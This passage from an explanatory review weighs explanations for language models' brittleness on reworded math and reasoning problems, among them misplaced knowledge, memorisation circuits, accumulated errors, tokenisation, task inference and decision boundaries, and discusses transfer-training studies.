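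The successful patches mostly moved a vector from an early or late layer to a middle one. Dai and colleagues therefore propose *knowledge–circuit misalignment*, in which fine-tuning stores a fact where the model can recite it, but the circuit for multi-step reasoning needs it in the middle layers. Once the model can recite the fact, its error on the training examples is so small that further training does little to make the fact available elsewhere.

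The controls are better than in most of these studies. For Qwen2.5-7B, self-patching raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, whereas a vector from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19%. Patching at random positions in the question worked far less often than patching at the name. However, the method uses the known answer to pick the best of 784 possible layer pairs (the model has 28 layers) for each question, so a pair could easily succeed by chance. But two pairs fixed in advance still gave 41%, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

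This is fairly good evidence that moving activations can let a model use an ability it already has, which is close to claim 4. It doesn't support claim 3, because Dai and colleagues did not find a wrong circuit, and the failing questions were not reworded versions of questions the model could answer. The failure is more like that of the small transformers that could not combine two facts because their upper layers had no copy of the second fact. A fact stored in the wrong place should cause failures however the question is worded, so this mechanism alone would not explain why the model fails Tom's problem only with "5 dollars".

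### Memory and reasoning

Misselection could also mean that a model recalls an answer when it should calculate, or the reverse. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal signal that distinguishes the two. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each of many exam questions required, and added other questions that clearly called for either calculation or memory. Then they ran four models on both kinds and computed

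r = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for memory questions

at the last token of the question. Adding a multiple of r to the model's vectors pushes it towards reasoning, and subtracting it pushes it towards recall.

Pushing the models in the appropriate direction raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the exam questions that required reasoning from 29.2% to 44.7%. Several other gains were about one point or less. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models towards recall, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. They take this as a sign that the models had partly memorised GSM8K.

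The closest they come to misselection is a set of 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong while its vector was on the side that did not match GPT-4o's rating. One question asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. The speed stays the same, but the model tried to calculate it and answered that it would be a quarter of the original. After the researchers moved the vector to the matching side, the model answered about a fifth of the set correctly, including this question.

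Here the model seems to apply a process that suits other questions, and changing the process corrects the answer. But all 184 answers were already wrong, so a shift in a random direction might also have corrected some of them, and the main text doesn't compare r with a random direction of the same length. The signal also seems graded, because the vector's position along r rose steadily with GPT-4o's rating. Tom's problem requires calculation in either format, so r would explain the flip only if "5 dollars" shifted the model towards recall, which Hong and colleagues did not test.

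In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for separate circuits instead of a direction. They gave 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions to Qwen2.5-7B, then disabled the components most active for each kind. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Removing random components of the same total size lowered accuracy by about 2% on each.

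We would want to see this pattern for two price formats, and the experiment includes an equally large unrelated intervention for comparison. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also say that early layers specialise in recall and late layers in reasoning, which doesn't match their table of consistently specialised layers. The table lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and as many as 15 layers, up to layer 25, for recall. Even if the result holds, it does not show that recall or reasoning is fragmented, because they are different skills. The researchers also did not trace any error to the model using the wrong set of components.

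The evidence that context can trigger recall is better for text that a model recites word for word. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the small model GPT-Neo-125M could continue exactly. They shortened the start of each passage until the model stopped reciting, to find contexts where the next token decides whether it recites or writes something new. Then they looked for the connections inside the model that start a recitation and those that keep it going.

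The circuits that start a recitation could also continue one, but not vice versa. Connections that blocked recitation of Wikipedia text also blocked it in code, emails and web pages, while those that triggered it depended more on the type of text. Claims 2 and 3 predict a trigger tied to a certain kind of context. However, these circuits retrieve particular passages and do not solve problems, and reciting a familiar passage is a reasonable way to predict how it continues. To show misselection, researchers would need a case where the same trigger makes the model recite a familiar solution when the problem needs a different one.

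The interpretability company Goodfire instead looked for memorisation in a model's weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. A single memorised text may depend heavily on a direction that hardly matters for other texts, so that direction has low curvature when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts depend on have high average curvature. The researchers estimated these averages and edited the weights to reduce the influence of directions associated with memorisation.

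In one example, the edited model did better on the expression "False or not (True) and False", which resembles the expressions with parentheses that phi-1.5 had trouble with. If memorised material was interfering with a mechanism that could already solve the problem, removing it might well repair the answer. That would be a version of claim 4 in which the fix is less interference rather than a different circuit. But a single example could be luck, and the edit changes the weights for every prompt, so it does not reveal which circuit produced the original error. Comparing this edit with one of the same size to unrelated directions, on many such expressions, would show whether the improvement came from removing memorised material.

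## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

Even a model with a single circuit for a skill can fail when the context changes slightly. Scoring errors and contaminated test problems account for some reported failures, but at least five other explanations apply to genuine failures. Some would replace the subgraph explanation, while others could be true alongside it, because a model that holds a skill in fragments can also split up numbers badly or misread a question.

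### Small errors that add up

Suppose a model has one general mechanism and uses it ten times to solve a problem. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, it reaches the right answer with probability p¹⁰. This is about 90% at p = 0.99 and about 74% at p = 0.97. A new wording could therefore lower accuracy considerably by making each step slightly less reliable.

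*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to one half. The answer is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 23 at p = 0.97.

They also tested whether models fail at long tasks when they know exactly what to do. Each model received a list that assigned a number to every word. In each turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through 15 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, partly because a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the model made more errors in later turns.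 Reasoning models largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

The assumption of independent errors is also too simple. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, and report that a formula of this kind fits the results badly. They assume instead that attention is slightly imprecise, that the resulting errors build up as the input gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

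accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0025, accuracy is 98% at length 10, 63% at length 20 and 22% at length 40. Independent errors that gave 98% at length 10 would still leave 93% at length 40. A model can thus seem to master a task and then fail abruptly on longer versions, even though its method never changes.

The formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it failed completely on one until the researchers modified the task. A version with a different power of c fitted about as well, so the fit does not confirm the assumed cause. Raju and Netrapalli also found some evidence that models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic, which is closer to the fragmentation explanation.

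In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues also proved that if errors are independent and rarely cancel out, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Accumulated errors could therefore explain GPT-3's failure on longer multiplications without memorised pieces.

Accumulation explains much less about short problems. Tom's problem has two steps, so a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.97 would lower accuracy only from 98% to 94%. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by at least 26 points when the format of the numbers changed. Even for a five-step problem, p would have to fall from 0.99 to about 0.93, making each step seven times as likely to fail. Accumulation wouldn't explain why writing "5 dollars" has such a large effect on each step.

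This explanation assumes one imprecise mechanism instead of fragmented subgraphs. It predicts that a new format will lower accuracy only slightly on one-step problems and more with each added step. If the format instead makes the model run the wrong circuit from the start, accuracy should fall about as much on one-step problems as on ten-step problems.

### Probable answers and familiar tasks

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so they may favour common text even when a task has only one right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% if it was an improbable one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

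The effect is like combining evidence with a prior expectation. If the prompt favours 29 over 30 by 4 to 1, but 30 is ten times as common in the training text, the combined odds favour 30 by 10 to 4. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

Models also do better on familiar tasks. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts it by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher, but turned the same sentence in the rare cipher into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

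Claim 2 of the subgraph explanation also predicts better results on common tasks, so only the effect of the answer's probability distinguishes the two explanations. If surface features of the question select a circuit, there is no obvious reason for that circuit to work better when the answer is a common phrase.

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers to separate these influences from the number of steps. A shift of 12 takes more counting along the alphabet than a shift of 2, but a shift of 25 is easy because the model can go one letter in the other direction. GPT-4 decoded seven-letter words with all 25 shifts, writing down one letter at a time. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, but it peaked again at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps and is also the most common. Accuracy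 also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. In a regression that included the number of steps, how common the shift is and the probability of the answer, each had a statistically significant effect, so no single explanation accounts for GPT-4's errors even on this simple task.

Some details resemble fragmentation. When GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter for a common word, it still gave the right word in 55 of 84 cases at shift 13, but in only 34 of 74 at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that a memorised direct route from the coded word to the answer competes with the written letters at shift 13. The model would then have two circuits for one skill, but both would contribute to the answer. GPT-4 also sometimes shifted letters by the right number of places in the wrong direction, as if it had mixed up two methods.

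Training for reasoning weakens these effects. A follow-up paper, *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the tasks were harder, it again did better on the common versions. For example, it was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Later models may have less trouble.

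A tendency to favour probable outputs is compatible with fragmentation, but it explains Tom's problem poorly. The right answer is 30 in both wordings, and 45 is not obviously the more common number. If this tendency causes the flips, most of them should go from a rarer answer to a more common one.

### Where tokens begin and end

Rewriting a number or name can change how the model's input is split into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the groups in a sum then may not line up with those in its answer:

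```
no commas:    830|208|0  +  352|945|6  =  118|315|36
with commas:  8|302|080  +  3|529|456  =  11|831|536
```

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that adding commas raised accuracy on such sums from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The familiarity of commas doesn't seem to explain the gain, since unusual separators, as in "8#302#080", worked about as well. Separators that kept the original digit groups didn't help.

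GPT-3.5's errors were also regular. When the sum had more digits than either number and there were no commas, accuracy dropped to about 8%. Apart from a few invalid answers, the wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no difference. Singh and Strouse take this as a sign that the model follows a systematic procedure rather than loosely matching each sum to similar ones from training. If they are right, a single procedure fails because its inputs are badly aligned, and this explanation would replace claims 3 and 4.

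Commas still change the text, though. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the text identical and changed only the token boundaries, for example by splitting the token "cat" into "c" and "at". Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance with random splits, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Grouping digits from the right, however, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences from 36.5% to 70.2%.

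These results set a rough limit on how many flips tokenisation can explain. With random splits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% to 81.2%, so at most 18.8% of the problems can have changed from right to wrong. Reformatting numbers disturbs the tokens much less, yet Han and colleagues reported that it produced a flip rate of 39.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies may have used different model versions and scoring, but token boundaries alone seem unlikely to have caused most of those flips.

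Zheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, and base models did far worse on oddly split prompts. They often seemed to understand the prompt but replied with misspelled nonsense, as if continuing a text full of typos. Even tuned models do not always treat two splits of a word as the same word. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes "phantom edits", in which a model that should replace a word outputs the same word in different tokens.

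Tokenisation explains errors with long numbers and rare names better than it explains the error in Tom's problem, where the 5 is probably its own token in both versions. If tokenisation is the cause, changing the token boundaries without changing the text can produce the error, and restoring them can fix it.

### What the question seems to ask

People also use everything in a question to work out what it means. Word problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a reader may reasonably assume that an added price or discount belongs in the calculation. A model that does the same could be applying a general method correctly, but to a different problem from the intended one.

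In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school word problems, and accuracy dropped dramatically. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as we would expect if it had assumed that everything in the problem mattered. But a supporter of Chollet's picture could say that the instruction led the model to retrieve a better program. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one also helped, which suggests that some of the errors varied between samples rather than coming from a consistent interpretation of the question.

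Extra context can also clarify what a prompt means. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, they shifted towards "Spanish". The added sentence makes the intended question clearer without containing the answer. However, adding random tokens slightly lowered the right answer's score in most of the models tested, and it is hard to see what task a model could reasonably infer from those.

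Task inference cannot explain every effect of an irrelevant sentence either. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark with controlled distractions and found that they impaired both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. A model that misread the question could choose the wrong steps, but it should still carry them out correctly.

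The best evidence for task inference is the rerun of *GSM-Symbolic* in which accuracy hardly fell once another model had removed the ambiguous clauses. A comparison with people would be more convincing than relying on a language model to identify ambiguity. If many people also subtracted the price of the pen that Tom put back, the model's error would be a reasonable reading of an unclear problem, but if almost nobody did, we would need another explanation.

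If the model errs because it inferred a different task, task inference replaces the subgraph explanation, since the model can make that error without fragmented subgraphs. Task inference explains little when only the format changes, because "5 dollars" doesn't suggest a different task.

### Answers near a boundary

We can picture a model's possible inputs as a space divided into regions, one for each answer. The line between two regions is a *decision boundary*. If boundaries run close to ordinary inputs, many small changes will cross one and change the answer. Research on this began with adversarial examples in image recognition, where a change that people hardly notice can make a classifier give the wrong label.

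Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these errors to *non-robust features*. These are real patterns in the training data that predict the label very well, but people can't recognise them and small changes can disturb them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns are useful in the way that ordinary features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use them at all. Those examples would come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

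If the cause lies in the data, other models trained on the same data should be vulnerable to the same change, whereas a blind spot should be specific to one model. Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. That looks more like blind spots, though the models they tested also had different training data.

A model may also be too small to have smooth boundaries. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a low constant means that small edits have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for many kinds of data, fitting the training examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is the number of input dimensions. If n is the number of examples and p the number of parameters, the lower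 bound on the constant grows like

√(n·d / p)

With a million examples and 1,000 dimensions, about a million parameters are enough to fit the data, but the bound doesn't fall to about 1 until the model has a billion parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data and proves a weaker bound, √(n/p), so in some cases far fewer than a billion may be enough.

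It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The theorem is about models that fit their training data almost perfectly, including its noise, and a large language model can store only a small part of its data. It is also unclear how far apart "$5" and "5 dollars" are as inputs. More direct evidence comes from prompts that contain examples of two categories and ask the model to classify new cases. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the boundaries between the two categories were often irregular even when accuracy on test cases was high.

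Some versions of this explanation are compatible with fragmentation. A non-robust feature, such as a colon that happened to accompany certain answers in training, could select which circuit the model uses. But a single mechanism with an irregular boundary would also be brittle. In that case, any harmless edit of similar size should hurt performance about as much as "5 dollars" does. If number format selects the circuit, the "5 dollars" edit should hurt performance more than other edits of that size, across many different problems.

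### Comparing the predictions

The table shows which properties of a problem each explanation ties errors to.

| Explanation | Number of steps | Probability of the answer | Token boundaries | Similarity to another familiar problem | Relation to fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph explanation | Not directly | No | Only if they select the circuit | Yes | Requires it |
| Accumulated errors | Yes | No | No | No | Replaces it |
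| Probable outputs | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the other task is more common | Compatible |
| Tokenisation | No | No | Yes | No | Replaces misselection |
| Task inference | No | No | No | Yes, if a reader could confuse them | Replaces it |
| Nearby boundaries | No | No | Only as with any small edit | No | Compatible in some versions |

Checking whether errors depend on similarity to another problem is the least decisive test, because three explanations predict that they do. Tom's one-notebook answer, 45, could come from a wrong circuit, a misreading of "each" or a preference for simpler, more common problems. Researchers could separate these by writing many versions of the problem. If the number format triggers a wrong circuit, the model should give the one-notebook answer only in that format. If the model misreads "each", it should do so less often when the problem says "5 dollars for every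 single notebook". If it prefers common problems, that preference should be stronger for rarer kinds of purchase.

The causes can also combine, as they did in the cipher experiments. A slightly awkward token split might make each step less reliable, and a long problem would then magnify the effect. Varying several properties independently and estimating the effect of each, as Prabhakar and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than looking for one explanation for every failure.

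### Training on one change and testing on another

A *transfer test* checks whether a model trained to withstand one kind of change also copes better with another. For example, researchers could train a model on problems with rewritten numbers and test it on problems with new names or irrelevant sentences. If the skill is fragmented, training should mostly improve the fragments used on the training problems and help little with other changes. If the model uses a shared mechanism for all the problems, improving that mechanism should help with several kinds of change.

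Neither outcome would be conclusive. Transfer could also be low if the model used a shared mechanism with a separate converter for each number format. Any training that improves a model's mathematics will make most kinds of failure rarer, so researchers need to compare the model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

Training does help with new examples of the same kind of change. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), models trained on more prompt formats generally became more accurate and consistent on unseen formats. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B trained on difficult paraphrases of factual questions, it failed less often on other data sets and on paraphrases written by other models. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), varying the answer format also made models more consistent, and additional multiple-choice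 training could not explain the gains. Even the larger models could still answer clearly fewer questions in all formats than in one.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test. They trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.210 on the worst test template when trained with one prompt template per data set. Training with several templates per data set, but only one in each batch, raised that score to 0.363 and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. So some of the robustness carried over to new tasks. But every method left a gap between the best and worst templates, as large as 40–57% of performance, and several of the methods lowered the worst score on Llama-3.1-8B.

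Two methods designed for consistency did no better in most cases. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to equivalent prompts. For both Llama models, it produced the most consistent probabilities on data like the training data, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN makes the internal vectors of equivalent prompts more alike than those of different ones. It did this very well when the prompt came with its answer, as in training, but the advantage nearly vanished when the vectors were measured at the end of the prompt, without the answer. Both results look more like patching than a general improvement in how the model reads prompts. However, Sadrieh and Štefánik did not fully tune these methods and tested only one of each type.

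They also compared the weight changes that different templates required, and found conflicting directions for 57–64% of the weights. The comparison may be evidence against separate circuits. If each template had its own circuit, the changes would mostly affect different weights and have a similarity near 0. The average similarity between two templates' changes was 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they mostly pointed the same way. If a weight counts as conflicting whenever any two templates' changes to it differ in direction, the share in conflict also depends on the number of templates. With five templates and random directions, it would be about 94%.

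Models can sometimes use a skill outside the single context in which they learned it, which is evidence against a strong form of claim 2. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), models learned to produce random numbers from a specified distribution, always with the same prompt template. The researchers then reworded the prompt, wrote the parameters in another format, or put an unrelated sentence about the weather first. For the four larger models, results differed by at most 0.06 between versions. The models had probably learned to cope with such rewordings before this training, but that would itself require a shared way of reading prompts.

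Fragility can fall sharply over the whole course of a model's later training. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. A problem counted as fragile if the model solved at least one paraphrase but not all three. Among problems solved at least once, the fragile share fell from 51% in the base model to 6% in the final model for Qwen3-4B, and from 40% to 3% for Qwen3-8B. For DSMath-7B, it fell from 77% to 54% after training on worked solutions, but reinforcement learning did not reduce it further (56%).

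Greater accuracy would have lowered these figures even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each paraphrase within 16 attempts. It solves all three 73% of the time and almost always solves at least one, so about 27% of problems are fragile. If the chance rises to 98%, only about 6% are. The Qwen models became much more accurate, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from handling paraphrases better.

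The broadest transfer comes from a method that teaches models to ignore surface details. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers in grade-school problems with symbols and trained models to write solutions using those symbols, such as "payment − quantity × price" for Tom's problem. An equation solver then calculated the answer. This almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy from changed numbers and greatly reduced the loss from irrelevant conditions. The models also improved on other mathematical and general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct abstractions worked better than ordinary training on the abstract solutions.

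Part of this robustness comes from outside the trained model. A separate 70-billion-parameter model replaced the numbers with symbols, so changes to the numbers hardly reached the trained model. The solver also removed arithmetic errors. The results for irrelevant conditions are more informative, because the trained model still had to decide which quantities to use. They suggest that several kinds of brittleness have a common cause that training can reduce. A shared mechanism explains this more easily than separate memorised fragments do.

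Surface changes and changes of method may need different remedies. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends measuring them separately and, for failures of method, training on different forms of the same proof plan. For a full test of transfer, researchers could train one copy of a model on each kind of change, such as new names, number formats, irrelevant sentences and altered methods, then test every copy on all of them. If fragmentation is the cause, each copy should outperform a copy with ordinary training mainly on the kind of change it was trained on.
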